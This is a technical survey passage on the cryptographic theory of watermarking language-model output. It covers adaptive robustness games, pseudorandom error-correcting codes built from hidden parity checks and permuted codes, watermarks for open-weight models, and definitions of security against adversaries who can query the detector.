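In the *adaptive* game, the adversary behaves more like a real user:

1. The adversary sends as many prompts to Wat as it likes and may choose each one after reading the earlier responses.
2. The adversary writes x̂, which may draw on any of the responses. R receives all the prompts and responses.

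Reading the response helps the adversary choose which tokens to edit. Suppose that a response has 2,000 tokens, that only one 200-token passage has enough entropy to carry the watermark, and that R permits changes to 10% of the tokens. Random edits would change about 20 tokens of that passage, but an adversary who recognises it can use all 200 edits to replace it. This is why Mazor and colleagues require more entropy when the edits are arbitrary than when they are random.

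In the adaptive game, the adversary may combine several responses and write prompts after seeing watermarked text, so its prompts can depend on the key. The game extends the adaptive completeness definition of Cohen and colleagues to edited text. They point out that the earlier definitions did not guarantee detection of even an unedited response to a user's second prompt.

The terminology is confusing. Cohen and colleagues call the one-response game "non-adaptive". Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, call errors "oblivious" if they come from a process with no memory of earlier outputs. Under both definitions, the adversary may see the text it is editing. Golowich and Moitra's guarantee, for example, assumes that the adversary has seen no earlier codewords, as Lin and colleagues and Song and Shahabi note.

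### A scheme that fails at the second query

An undetectable scheme that is robust in the one-response game may not be robust in the adaptive game, even though seeing more responses that look like ordinary model text seems unlikely to help the adversary. An earlier version of the paper by Cohen and colleagues claimed a general proof that, for certain schemes, one-response robustness implies adaptive robustness. They withdrew the claim after Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a flaw in the proof and suggested a counterexample.

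The counterexample starts from any scheme that is sound and robust in the one-response game. It keeps Gen and Ver but replaces Wat by a new algorithm Wat′, which first runs Ver on the user's prompt:

- If Ver does not flag the prompt, Wat′ answers with Wat.
- If Ver flags the prompt, Wat′ answers with the original model, so the response has no watermark.

In the one-response game, the prompt does not depend on the key, so by soundness Ver flags the prompt with only negligible probability. Wat′ therefore behaves like Wat and is just as robust. The same holds in the blind game.

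In the adaptive game, the adversary can ask for a response and send it back as its next prompt. Ver flags this prompt, so Wat′ returns a response without a watermark, which the adversary submits unchanged. If this second response has enough entropy, R outputs 1 because the text is exactly what Wat′ returned. But Ver does not flag it, as long as the model generated new text instead of repeating the prompt. The adversary wins without editing anything, so the scheme is not even complete in the adaptive sense.

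This scheme is contrived, but the query that breaks it is ordinary. Users make the same request when they paste a draft back into a chatbot and ask for a better version. Undetectability doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack works without revealing anything about the key. The adversary needs only a text that depends on the key, and every watermarked response does.

### Why the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir withstands many queries

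Each scheme therefore needs its own proof of robustness in the adaptive game. Cohen and colleagues give one for the substring-complete scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, where R requires that one passage with enough entropy survive word for word.

The one-response case follows directly from substring completeness, which covers every passage of a response at once.

To extend this to many queries, suppose that an adversary A makes q queries and wins the adaptive game with probability f. As in the undetectability proof, we can replace the PRF with a random function O. We then build an adversary A₁ for the one-response game:

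1. A₁ creates its own random function O′ and picks a random number j between 1 and q.
2. A₁ runs A and answers its queries by running Wat with O′, except for the j-th query, which it passes to the real Wat with O.
3. A₁ outputs whatever text A outputs.

If A wins, its text contains a qualifying passage from at least one of the q responses. With probability at least 1/q, the j-th response is one of these, and then A₁ wins the one-response game. So f is at most q times the winning probability in the one-response game, plus a negligible term. If that winning probability is at most 2⁻⁶⁰, an adversary with about a million (2²⁰) queries wins with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, plus the negligible term.

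The argument works only if A's view is the same as in the real game, even though A₁ uses two different functions. Cohen and colleagues show that this follows from a property they call *unpredictability*. A scheme is unpredictable if an adversary who can query O directly has only a negligible chance of finding a prompt that makes Wat apply O to an input the adversary has already used. The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir has this property because, as in the undetectability proof, a new seed matches any particular earlier input with probability at most 2^(−λ).

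The contrived scheme is not unpredictable, because when the prompt is an earlier response, Wat′ runs Ver on it, and Ver applies O to the seeds that produced the response. This breaks A₁'s simulation. The earlier response carries the watermark of O′, so Ver with O does not flag it, and Wat′ returns a watermarked response where the real game would have returned an unwatermarked one.

This result covers an adversary that knows a lot but may make few edits. Alrabiah and colleagues describe the tolerated error rate as on the order of 1/λ, so it shrinks as the key grows. They prove, as Cohen and colleagues had conjectured, that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom code (described in the next section) is adaptively robust to a constant rate of substitutions.

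### Access to the detector, and to its key

If a provider lets the public check texts, as schools and publishers would probably want, the adversary can also send texts to Ver and see whether it flags them. This is a fourth level of knowledge, with its own definitions. Alrabiah and colleagues note that several practical attacks already query the generator or the detector to remove or forge watermarks.

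Christ, Golowich and colleagues go further and give the adversary the detection key and unlimited computing time. They call robustness in this setting *strongly adaptive*. It would let a provider publish the key so that anyone could check a text, without making the watermark easier to remove. Ordinary error-correcting codes already have the corresponding property. A code that corrects every pattern of errors up to some rate does so no matter who chose the pattern or what they knew.

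Their watermark is undetectable under a slight variant of the permuted codes conjecture. It works for any constant entropy per token α and tolerates a fraction of edits roughly proportional to α⁷, so halving the entropy per token reduces the tolerated fraction by a factor of about 128. Like the result for the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, this guarantee holds against an adversary that knows a great deal but can make few edits.

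| What the adversary has | Who proved robustness | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Christ and Gunn | random substitutions, and random deletions if entropy is spread evenly |
| Nothing | Mazor and colleagues | random replacements of tokens, and random deletions for "natural" prompts |
| One response | Christ and colleagues | any edits that leave a passage with enough entropy unbroken |
| One response | Golowich and Moitra | a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions |
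| Many responses | Cohen and colleagues, for the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir | any edits that leave a passage with enough entropy unbroken |
| Many responses | Alrabiah and colleagues | substitutions in just under half of a codeword's bits |
| Many responses and the detector | Alrabiah and colleagues | substitutions in just under a quarter of a codeword's bits |
| The detection key | Christ, Golowich and colleagues | a small constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions |

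For a fixed R, a guarantee at one level implies the same guarantee at every level above it in the table. The two results of Alrabiah and colleagues are for codes, and a watermark built from such a code tolerates fewer edits than the code itself because embedding the codeword in text already introduces errors.

### What no definition can require

Two theorems limit how much robustness a definition can require. Christ and colleagues prove that if users can fix the start of a response, no undetectable scheme is unremovable, because some efficient user can obtain text distributed almost exactly like the original model's. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in 2023 that no watermark withstands an adversary who can turn any response into a uniformly random response of the same quality, according to a summary by Christ, Golowich and colleagues.

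Both theorems depend on assumptions about the adversary. Christ and colleagues assume that the adversary can fix the start of a response. Some chatbots do not allow this, although a scheme that works for every model must also work for those that do. They estimated that removing the watermark this way would have cost about $960 at 2023 prices for an 8,000-token GPT-4 response that normally cost $0.48. Zhang and colleagues' assumption is harder to assess because it depends on how well an adversary can rewrite text without a strong model of its own.

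These theorems do not contradict the positive results in the table. The adversary's final text need not be close to any response it received, and if it isn't, R outputs 0 and the adversary has not won. Definitions therefore remain achievable if R requires a substantial passage to remain intact, or if it limits the Hamming or edit distance to a small enough fraction of the text. This holds even against an adversary with the detection key, so the limit on edits matters more here than any limit on what the adversary knows.

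A robustness definition cannot be met if R accepts every text that answers the question equally well, because the adversary of Zhang and colleagues can reach all of these texts. Readers may still see a thorough paraphrase or a translation as the model's work, but none of the guarantees in the table cover it. Anthropic likewise warns that heavily rewritten text may not show its watermark. Cohen and colleagues argue that watermarks are still useful, since requiring even a little extra work can make misuse significantly harder.

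### When the adversary holds the weights

In all these games, the provider runs Wat. If the provider publishes the model's weights, users can replace the sampling program with their own, which removes any watermark that exists only in that program. A watermark for an open model has to change the probabilities that the model itself computes.

Christ, Gunn, Malkin and Raykova proposed such a scheme in 2024. It adds the same random Gaussian vector to the logits at every step, and Ver measures how strongly the text correlates with this vector. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, say they know of no other earlier result for open models. They consider its theoretical support only partly rigorous because, for example, it assumes that the model's next-token distribution is roughly uniform over some set of tokens.

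Abdalla and Vershynin keep soundness and completeness but replace undetectability with *unremovability*, since the adversary now knows too much for the earlier game. Their game, in outline, is as follows:

1. The provider draws a secret key and uses it to change the model's token probabilities from p to q.
2. The adversary learns q and may change the model's input, its parameters and even its architecture.
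3. The adversary tries to approximate the original probabilities p in polynomial time.

The scheme is unremovable if no adversary without the key succeeds. The definition must limit what the adversary knows, because otherwise the adversary could train a new model. The game doesn't use R, since someone with the weights doesn't need to start from a watermarked response. But the winning condition is narrow, because an adversary who ends up with an unwatermarked model that differs from the original and writes equally well has not won, even though the provider would surely consider the watermark removed.

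The scheme adds a new random vector Δ = G + rεμ to the logits at every token. G is normally distributed noise with standard deviation ε, and r is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The vector μ has length 1 and is nonzero only at k randomly chosen tokens out of the d in the vocabulary. The vectors G are the key. For each token in a text, Ver looks up the corresponding entry of G, then averages these entries. The average is near zero for unrelated text. It is positive for watermarked text because the model more often picks tokens whose logits went up.

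To remove the noise accurately, the adversary would have to estimate μ. If a conjecture about the hardness of finding hidden patterns in random graphs holds, a theorem of Brennan and Bresler implies that any efficient method of estimating μ needs on the order of k² samples of Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Abdalla and Vershynin choose k so that k² exceeds the number N of tokens in the text. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, k could be 63. The adversary would then need about 4,000 samples but would have only 1,000.

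They conclude that any normal distribution the adversary can learn differs from the true distribution of the watermarked logits by a *total variation distance* of at least 0.4. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The constant 0.4 seems to be wrong, because the proof compares two normal distributions whose means are half a standard deviation apart, for which the standard formula gives about 0.2. This does not affect the structure of the argument, which needs only some constant gap.

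A more serious problem is that the unremovability and completeness theorems apply to texts of very different lengths. Unremovability requires N to be well below the vocabulary size. With the stated constants, completeness at a 1% false-alarm rate requires more than 53 million tokens, even with the largest permitted ε and the most random text possible. No text length satisfies both conditions for a vocabulary of 100,000. Abdalla and Vershynin did not try to optimise the constants, so better analysis might narrow the gap.

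The game also assumes that the vectors G stay secret while the model uses them at every step. The paper's abstract gives the adversary access to "most of the model", which would fit a company that runs a model and reveals all its token probabilities. It fits less well when users run the model on their own computers, because they would then also have the program that adds the vectors.

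## Pseudorandom codes: watermarks that survive a constant rate of errors

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir loses its guarantee when edits are scattered through a text, because each PRF call depends on a long unbroken passage. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn illustrate the problem with a toy code. Its first ℓ bits are random, and every later bit is the output of a PRF on the ℓ bits before it. The detector counts how many positions satisfy this relation.

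With ℓ = 128 and 5% of the bits flipped, a relation survives intact with probability 0.95¹²⁹, or about 0.13%. The detector would need about 14 million relations to detect the signal at five standard deviations. With ℓ = 20, about a third of the relations survive, but among about 1,200 codewords, two will probably begin with the same 20 bits and therefore be identical. To tolerate a fixed percentage of errors, ℓ has to stay constant as the security parameter grows, so a small number of codewords is enough to expose the pattern.

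### Codewords that look random

A *pseudorandom code*, or PRC, avoids this tradeoff. It has three algorithms. KeyGen outputs the keys, Encode turns a message into a codeword of n bits, and Decode takes any string and outputs either a message or ⊥, meaning "no message". Christ and Gunn require three properties:

- **Pseudorandomness.** The adversary has oracle access either to Encode or to a source that answers every query with n fresh random bits, even if the query is a repeat. Every PPT adversary has negligible advantage in telling them apart.
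- **Soundness.** For every fixed string c, Decode(c) = ⊥ except with negligible probability over the choice of key.
- **Error correction.** For every message m, if x is a codeword for m and E(x) is x after some errors, then Decode(E(x)) = m except with negligible probability.

The random process E is a *channel*. A channel is p-bounded if it only flips bits, and at most a fraction p of them. "Constant rate" means that p stays the same as n grows. A *zero-bit* PRC has only one possible message, which is enough for a watermark whose detector outputs yes or no.

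Encryption provides pseudorandomness and ordinary codes provide error correction, but simply combining the two fails in either order. A standard way to encrypt m is to send a random string r together with m ⊕ F_sk(r). If one bit of r changes, the receiver computes a completely different mask and recovers nothing, even if m was an error-correcting codeword. If the sender instead adds error correction after encrypting, for example by writing every bit three times, anyone can see the repetition.

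In a *public-key* PRC, codewords look random even to someone who holds the encoding key, and only the decoding key is secret. In the public-key watermark of Fairoze and colleagues, by contrast, the detection key is public and the watermarking key is secret. A provider watermarking with a public-key PRC would still keep the encoding key secret to prevent forgery.

### From codewords to text

Christ and Gunn build a watermark by replacing the randomness of the sampling program with a codeword. Suppose again that the text is a string of bits. Let p be the model's probability that the next bit is 1, and let x be the current bit of the codeword.

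- If p ≤ 1/2 and x = 0, Wat outputs 0. If x = 1, it outputs 1 with probability 2p.
- If p > 1/2 and x = 1, Wat outputs 1. If x = 0, it outputs 0 with probability 2(1 − p).

When x is a fair coin flip, Wat outputs 1 with probability exactly p in both cases. When p = 1/2, the text bit equals the codeword bit. When p = 0.1, the two agree 60% of the time, and when p is 0 or 1, they agree half the time by chance. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and Ver runs Decode on it.

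Undetectability follows from pseudorandomness in one step, as in the scheme of Mazor and colleagues. Wat draws a fresh codeword for every response, but Ver always checks for the same hidden structure. Its running time therefore does not grow with the number of responses, whereas it would if Ver had to search a list of stored seeds.

However, the model introduces many errors before anyone edits the text. If one bit in ten is a fair coin flip and the model fully determines the rest, 45% of the bits will differ from the codeword's on average. The code must therefore work at error rates close to one half, where bits match the codeword only slightly more often than chance.

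A long response contains several codewords in a row. The text so far influences the model's later probabilities, so the errors in one codeword can depend on earlier codewords, and through them on the key. The definition of error correction covers only channels that don't depend on the key, and an earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper contained a mistake because of this. They repaired the proof by masking each codeword with a one-time pad before embedding it.

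### Every robust undetectable watermark contains such a code

Alrabiah and colleagues show that, conversely, any undetectable, sound and robust watermark gives a zero-bit PRC. The construction prompts the model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange" and reads the words as 0 and 1. Wat with this prompt is the encoder, and Ver is the decoder. Undetectability makes the sequences pseudorandom, soundness of the watermark gives soundness of the code, and robustness lets the code correct the same edits that the watermark tolerates. The argument needs a model that answers this prompt with a truly random sequence. Real chatbots may not do so, but a scheme that works for every model must work for one that does.

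A designer who wants both properties therefore has to build a PRC, even if the design doesn't mention one. PRCs seem to need specific assumptions. Alrabiah and colleagues note that one-way functions suffice if the tolerated error rate may shrink as the code grows. For a constant rate, Christ, Golowich and colleagues report that two independent papers from 2025 rule out any construction that uses random oracles or public-key encryption as a black box, that is, only through their inputs and outputs. The known constructions therefore start from particular hard problems.

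### Hidden parity checks

A *parity check* of weight t is a set of t positions in a string. A string satisfies the check if it has an even number of 1s at those positions, which a random string does half of the time. Christ and Gunn's code hides a collection of such checks, and KeyGen works as follows:

1. It chooses r random checks of weight t and writes them as the rows of a matrix H, with 1s at the chosen positions.
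2. It chooses a random matrix G with n rows and d columns such that every column satisfies every check. In arithmetic modulo 2, this means HG = 0.
3. It chooses a random string z of n bits.

The encoding key is (G, z) and the decoding key is (H, z). Encode XORs a random selection of the columns of G, flips each bit with some small probability η, and XORs the result with z to produce a codeword. Decode XORs its input with z and counts how many of the parity checks in H hold. It outputs 1 if clearly more than half hold, and ⊥ otherwise.

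The string z is there for soundness. Without it, a string of n zeros would satisfy every check under every key, so Decode would always accept it.

Before the noise, a codeword satisfies all r checks, because XORing strings that satisfy a check gives another string that satisfies it. One wrong bit breaks a check, and a second wrong bit in the same check restores it. If each bit is wrong independently with probability p, a check holds with probability

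1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2.

(1 − 2p)^t is the *bias*, the share of checks that hold minus the share that fail. If the encoder's noise, the embedding and the edits together leave 10% of the bits wrong, and the checks have weight 10, the bias is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. About 55% of the checks then hold. With 2,000 checks, about 1,107 should hold, compared with about 1,000 in unwatermarked text. The excess is nearly five times the standard deviation of about 22.

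At an error rate of 20%, the bias falls to 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006. The expected excess is then only six checks, far too few to notice. If the model alone causes 45% errors, as in the earlier example, the bias is 10⁻¹⁰.

The detector in the proof is stricter than this calculation. It requires the share of satisfied checks to exceed one half by r^(−1/4), which is 15 percentage points for 2,000 checks. The toy codeword with 10% errors exceeds one half by only 5.4 points, so Decode would reject it. The required margin drops below 5.4 points only at about 120,000 checks, and the theorem requires n to be slightly larger than r.

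The weight t has to grow like log n. If it were constant, an adversary could test every set of t positions against a batch of codewords in polynomial time. If it grew faster than log n, the bias would be smaller than one over any polynomial, and no polynomial number of checks could detect it.

### Learning parity with noise

Without the encoder's noise, every codeword would be a combination of the same d columns, masked by the same z, and an observer could detect this by solving linear equations. With noise, the task becomes an instance of *learning parity with noise* (LPN). In its decision form, the adversary receives a random n × g matrix A of bits and a string of n bits. The string is either uniformly random or equal to As ⊕ e, where s is a secret string of g random bits and each bit of e is 1 with probability η. The LPN assumption for g and η is that every PPT adversary has negligible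 advantage in distinguishing the two cases.

If G were a uniformly random matrix, LPN would immediately make the codewords pseudorandom, even to someone who knows G. But then the provider could not recognise them either. The hidden checks in H solve this problem, and the proof has to show that planting them leaves G looking random. Christ and Gunn do this in two ways, so they need only one of these statements to be true:

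- For some constant η below 1/2, LPN holds for every secret length g that grows at least as fast as log² n.
- For some constants η below 1/2 and ε between 0 and 1, LPN holds with secrets of length n^ε, and the *planted XOR* problem is hard for matrices with 2n^ε columns and every check weight of order log n. This problem is to tell a random matrix from one whose columns all satisfy a single hidden check.

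In the first case, G has only about log² n columns. Christ and Gunn prove that G is then statistically close to a uniformly random matrix, even with 0.99n planted checks, so no further assumption about G is necessary. However, this case requires a stronger form of LPN. The secret has g ≈ log² n bits, so an adversary that runs in time polynomial in n can take 2^(O(√g)) steps. LPN must resist attacks of that length, not just attacks that run in time polynomial in g. The fastest known algorithm for constant noise takes far longer, roughly 2^(g/log g) steps.

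The second case needs a weaker LPN assumption but relies on the less familiar planted XOR problem. An earlier version of the paper assumed that this problem is hard when the number of columns is proportional to n. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published theorem disproves this, and the paper now uses fewer columns. The results did not change, but the need for this repair suggests giving more weight to the first case.

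Under either statement, for every constant p below 1/2 there is a zero-bit public-key PRC that corrects the errors of every p-bounded channel.

### Errors chosen after seeing other codewords

That theorem covers only errors that do not depend on the key. Someone who knows H can evade detection with a vanishing fraction of errors by choosing them to break as many checks as possible. The theorem also does not cover an adversary who has seen many codewords or has the encoding key, even if that adversary does not know H.

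Alrabiah and colleagues define a game for this case. The adversary receives the encoding key, chooses the random bits that Encode uses, and outputs a string that differs from the resulting codeword in at most δn places. It wins if Decode does not recover the message. A code is *adaptively δ-robust* if every PPT adversary wins with negligible probability. To prove that Christ and Gunn's code meets this definition, they change Encode to flip exactly ηn bits, so that an adversary who controls the randomness can't choose unusually heavy noise.

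**Choosing the checks last.** Given G, all matrices H that are consistent with it are equally likely. A typical G has far more consistent checks than the detector uses, about 2⁵¹ compared with about 2,000 when n = 2,048, t = 10 and d = 37. The adversary knows only G, so its view would be the same if KeyGen chose H only after the adversary had picked its errors. It is then enough to show that every pattern with few errors satisfies clearly more than half of *all* the consistent checks.

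**Averaging over all consistent checks.** The set of consistent checks depends on G in a complicated way, but a short calculation removes the difficulty. For an error pattern e,

bias of e over consistent checks = γ · Σ_c (bias of e ⊕ c over all checks of weight t),

where the sum runs over all 2^d combinations c of the columns of G, and γ is almost exactly 1 for nearly all G. The term with c = 0 is about (1 − 2w)^t, where w is the fraction of wrong bits, just as for independent errors. Each of the other terms is also close to a t-th power. Since Alrabiah and colleagues choose t to be even, a t-th power can't be negative, and the small corrections can't push any term much below −n^(−t/2). There are 2^d terms, and with d = (t log n)/3 this is n^(t/3), so together they can lower the bias by only about n^(−t/6). For long codewords this is much smaller than the first term.

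Once e is fixed, the r checks in H are a random sample of the consistent checks. Except with negligible probability, the share of them that e satisfies is close to the average over all consistent checks, so Decode detects the codeword.

The adversary can thus do little better than flip δn bits at random. The paper then builds *ideal* and *CCA-secure* codes to handle adversaries who can also query the decoder.

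### Why the limits are one half and one quarter

The proof works for every error rate δ below 1/2. No sound code can tolerate a rate of 1/2 or more, because an adversary who may change half of the bits can erase the codeword, as in the "Zero" and "One" example of Mazor and colleagues.

A watermark reaches this limit sooner because embedding it already introduces errors. When the model causes errors in 45% of the bits, the watermark can tolerate an editor adding errors in fewer than 5% of them. This limit is also unavoidable, since an adversary who randomised all the uncertain bits would change about 5% of the text and erase the signal.

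For a code that carries a one-bit message, the limit on the error rate is 1/4. Suppose the adversary has a codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1, each 1,000 bits long. Both look random, so they disagree in about 500 positions. The adversary builds a string that keeps the bits they share and takes half of the remaining bits from the first codeword and half from the second. This string differs from each codeword in about 250 positions, and Decode can't return both messages.

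Alrabiah and colleagues reach every error rate δ below 1/4 by using two independent pairs of matrices, one for each value of the bit. Decode outputs a bit only if the checks for that value accept and the checks for the other value reject. Codewords from the two codes are about n/2 apart, so a string within δn of a codeword from one code is more than n/4 away from every codeword of the other.

### Insertions and deletions

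A single deletion shifts all later bits, so the parity checks are applied to the wrong positions. The usual fixes in coding theory insert recognisable markers, which would make the codewords look less random.

Christ and Gunn handle random deletions with a *majority code*, which replaces each bit of an ordinary PRC codeword with a random block of T bits whose majority equals that bit. The blocks look random because the codeword bits do. If T = 101, a block typically has about eight more of one symbol than the other. The decoder cuts the received string into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. Random deletions shift the block boundaries only slightly, so each majority is still right more than half the time, and the underlying PRC corrects the errors.

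This argument works only if the deletions are spread evenly and, for text, the embedding errors behave like independent coin flips. Golowich and Moitra, in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models*, object that the errors in real text are not independent, because earlier words strongly influence later ones.

Golowich and Moitra's own code tolerates a constant rate of arbitrary edits. Instead of bits, it uses an alphabet of size polynomial in λ, and each symbol stands for a position in a binary codeword. An inserted or deleted symbol then affects the evidence about one position without changing what the other symbols mean. The binary codeword comes from a new PRC that relies on a *local weak PRF*, a function whose output depends on at most log n of its input bits, yet looks random, even with some noise, to an adversary who sees its values at random inputs. They regard the assumption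 that such functions exist as weaker than Christ and Gunn's assumption, which would also give public-key encryption.

Their watermark needs so much entropy per token because its alphabet is large, whereas language models produce on the order of one bit per word, according to Alrabiah and colleagues. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating several consecutive tokens as one "mega-token". But if a symbol covers 16 words, an editor who changes one word in 16 can alter every symbol, so grouping loses most of the robustness the code was meant to provide.

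### Quasipolynomial attacks and permuted codes

The parity-check code is open to a *quasipolynomial* attack under any choice of parameters. Its checks must have weight of order log n, so an adversary can try all of them in about n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,024, the attack takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Squaring that number requires a codeword of about 18,000 bits, whereas doubling the length would be enough if the running time were exponential in n.

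The attack does not contradict the security proof, which covers only polynomial-time attacks. However, Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out that every PRC before theirs had the same weakness, including Golowich and Moitra's, whose function depends on only log n bits. They also prove that quasipolynomial attacks work against a broader class, in which part of the codeword is a random string r and the rest is a function of r that tolerates a constant rate of errors.

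Their code of December 2025 has no small hidden pattern. It starts from a *Reed–Solomon code*, in which the symbols of a codeword are the values of a low-degree polynomial at n points. The key consists of secret permutations that stay the same for every codeword:

1. Encode draws a random Reed–Solomon codeword.
2. It shuffles the positions with a secret permutation.
3. At each position, it replaces the symbol according to a separate secret permutation of the alphabet.
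4. It replaces a constant fraction of the symbols by random ones.

The key holder undoes the permutations and runs an ordinary decoder, so the code corrects substitutions even if the adversary knows the key. A further construction turns this code into a binary one that tolerates a constant rate of arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions. The theorem gives no value for that constant.

Pseudorandomness depends on the *permuted codes conjecture*. It states that polynomially many codewords made this way look random if every linear relation among the original code's positions involves at least n^c positions, for some constant c > 0. This condition rules out the short parity checks that a brute-force search would find. Christ, Golowich and colleagues think the conjecture may hold even against attacks that take 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c.

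Some evidence supports the conjecture. It follows from the "permuted puzzles" conjecture, which cryptographers had already used for private database queries. Over an alphabet of constant size, a sample of about log n codewords is statistically close to random, although a user could collect many more. Each of the three kinds of scrambling is necessary. For example, if the alphabet is binary and Encode doesn't shuffle positions, the secret permutations of the alphabet amount to one fixed mask. XORing two codewords cancels the mask, as with the function sk ⊕ x, and leaves a codeword with roughly twice the noise, which an ordinary decoder can recognise. For now, a designer has to choose between codes based on LPN, which have a known quasipolynomial attack, and codes based on a newer conjecture, which have no known quasipolynomial attack.

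### Public-key codes for edits

Encoding with a permuted code requires the secret permutations. The conjecture would not apply if they were published, so this construction gives only secret-key codes. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) converts any binary PRC that corrects substitutions in somewhat more than a quarter of the bits into one that corrects edits. If the original code has a public encoding key, so does the converted code.

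Huang and colleagues use a known randomised map from strings to longer strings. At each step, the map copies the current input bit to the output, then either stays at that bit or moves to the next, each with probability 1/2. If two strings are k edits apart, their images differ in only O(k²) positions, with constant probability over these random choices, which can be public. To encode, they draw a codeword from the original PRC and find the string whose image is closest to it. The image must repeat a bit whenever the map stays in place, but a random-looking codeword violates this at about a quarter of its positions. The original PRC has to correct these violations, so it must tolerate an error rate of more than a quarter. To decode, they apply the map to the received text and run the original decoder. Since the map succeeds only with constant probability, a full codeword consists of many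 independent blocks, and one good block is enough to decode.

Because of the squared distance, the code tolerates only n^(1−c) edits for a constant c > 0, so the fraction of edits it tolerates shrinks as the codeword grows. With c = 1/2, a codeword 100 times as long tolerates only about ten times as many edits. The paper also raises the *rate*, the number of message bits per codeword bit, to nearly 1/2 for binary codes and nearly 1 for larger alphabets of constant size.

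*Quantum Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) combines a secret-key PRC with pseudorandom functions and permutations to make the encoder deterministic, so the same input always gives the same codeword.

| Code | Alphabet | Errors | Encoding key | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | binary | constant rate of substitutions, or of random deletions | can be public | subexponential LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
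| Golowich and Moitra | polynomial in λ | constant rate of any edits | secret, or public if built on Christ and Gunn's code | local weak PRFs |
| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | binary | constant rate of any edits, even by someone with the key | secret | permuted codes conjecture |
| Huang and colleagues | binary | n^(1−c) edits of any kind | can be public | the same as Christ and Gunn |

None of these codes combines a binary alphabet, a public encoding key and a constant rate of arbitrary edits.

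## Adversaries with a detection oracle, and definitions by an ideal system

In the undetectability game, the distinguisher D can send prompts but cannot run Ver. If a provider opens a website for checking texts, real users can do both, and a D with the same access wins with two queries. It asks the challenge oracle for a long, varied response and submits that response, unedited, to Ver. If the oracle is Wat, Ver flags the response because the scheme is complete. If the oracle is the original model, the response does not depend on the key, so by soundness Ver almost never flags it. D's advantage is therefore close to 1. Alrabiah and colleagues note the same problem for pseudorandom codes, where an adversary can recognise a codeword by sending it to the decoder.

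Every complete and sound scheme loses this game, so the game has to change. Encryption has a similar problem, because an attacker who can request decryptions could submit the ciphertext it is supposed to attack. Cryptographers normally forbid that one query. For a robust watermark, the ban would have to cover every text close to the response, since D could change one word and Ver would still flag the result. The game would then no longer test whether Ver's answers on edited texts reveal something about the key.

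The alternative lets D submit any text but changes the system that D compares with Wat and Ver. The comparison system has no watermark, but its detector still flags the responses D has received and any text close to them. D already knows which texts those are, so it learns nothing new from this detector.

### A real world and an ideal world

This is the *real/ideal* method of defining security. The designer describes an imaginary system that behaves perfectly, usually because a trusted party with a perfect memory runs it. The real system is secure if no efficient adversary can tell it apart from the imaginary one. Hopper, Molnar and Wagner's 2007 framework for pictures and music, which keeps a list of marked objects, already worked this way.

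Alrabiah and colleagues apply the method to secret-key PRCs. In the real game, a challenger runs KeyGen and answers the adversary's queries with Encode and Decode. In the ideal game, the challenger has no key:

1. It starts with an empty list.
2. When the adversary asks for an encoding of a message m, it returns n fresh random bits c and adds the pair (m, c) to the list.
3. When the adversary submits a string x for decoding, it looks for pairs whose c differs from x in at most δn positions. It returns the message from one such pair, chosen at random, or ⊥ if there is none.
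4. The adversary outputs a bit.

The code has *ideal δ-robust security* if every PPT adversary has negligible advantage in distinguishing the two games. With codewords of 10,000 bits and δ = 0.2, the ideal challenger returns m if the adversary has flipped 2,000 bits of a codeword and ⊥ if it has flipped 2,001. A real code must do the same for any set of positions that an efficient adversary can find.

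### One definition instead of three

This definition implies the three separate requirements on a PRC, with robustness in its adaptive form, because an adversary that violates any one of them can also tell the two games apart.

**Pseudorandomness.** An adversary that never uses the decoder sees codewords in the real game and fresh random strings in the ideal game. If it could tell these apart, it would distinguish the games.

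**Soundness.** Suppose Decode accepts some fixed string c with noticeable probability over the key. An adversary with c hard-coded can submit it before making any encoding query. The ideal challenger always answers ⊥ because its list is still empty, so any other answer reveals that the adversary is in the real game.

**Adaptive robustness.** Suppose an adversary A, after seeing many codewords, can produce a string x within δn of a codeword for m that does not decode to m. A distinguisher can run A, submit x for decoding and output 1 if the answer is not m. In the real game, it outputs 1 whenever A succeeds. In the ideal game, the answer can be wrong only if x is also within δn of a codeword for a different message. Two random strings differ in about half their positions, so for δ below 1/4 this almost never happens when n is large.

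The definition also requires any string more than δn away from every codeword to decode to ⊥, even if the adversary has seen thousands of codewords. None of the three requirements guarantees this; ordinary soundness covers only strings that do not depend on the key. The adversary therefore learns nothing from the decoder's answers, because it could predict them all by keeping a list of the codewords it has seen.

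### Why a code can be too robust

An adaptively robust code may fail to meet this definition because its decoder corrects too many errors. Adaptive robustness requires the right answer within δn errors and allows any answer beyond that. A real decoder does not suddenly fail at δn errors, and its answers beyond that point can depend on the key.

In the previous section's toy example, about 1,107 of the 2,000 parity checks hold when 10% of the bits are wrong, with a standard deviation of 22. If the decoder accepts when at least 1,100 hold, it accepts a given error pattern under a little over 60% of keys. Two patterns with the same number of errors can therefore receive different answers under the same key, depending on the secret positions of the checks. An adversary who can keep querying the decoder learns a little about those positions each time. The ideal challenger only counts errors, so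 it would give both patterns the same answer.

The decoder therefore needs a sharp threshold, which requires knowing exactly how far the submitted string is from the codeword. Decoding recovers the message m but not the codeword, because Encode is randomised and the same m has a huge number of possible codewords.

### A seed and a tag inside the message

Alrabiah and colleagues solve this by making the encoder's randomness recoverable. They use a PRF F with a secret key and replace Encode by the following procedure:

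1. Draw a fresh random seed r of λ bits.
2. Compute F(r, m) and split the result into two strings, R₁ and R₂.
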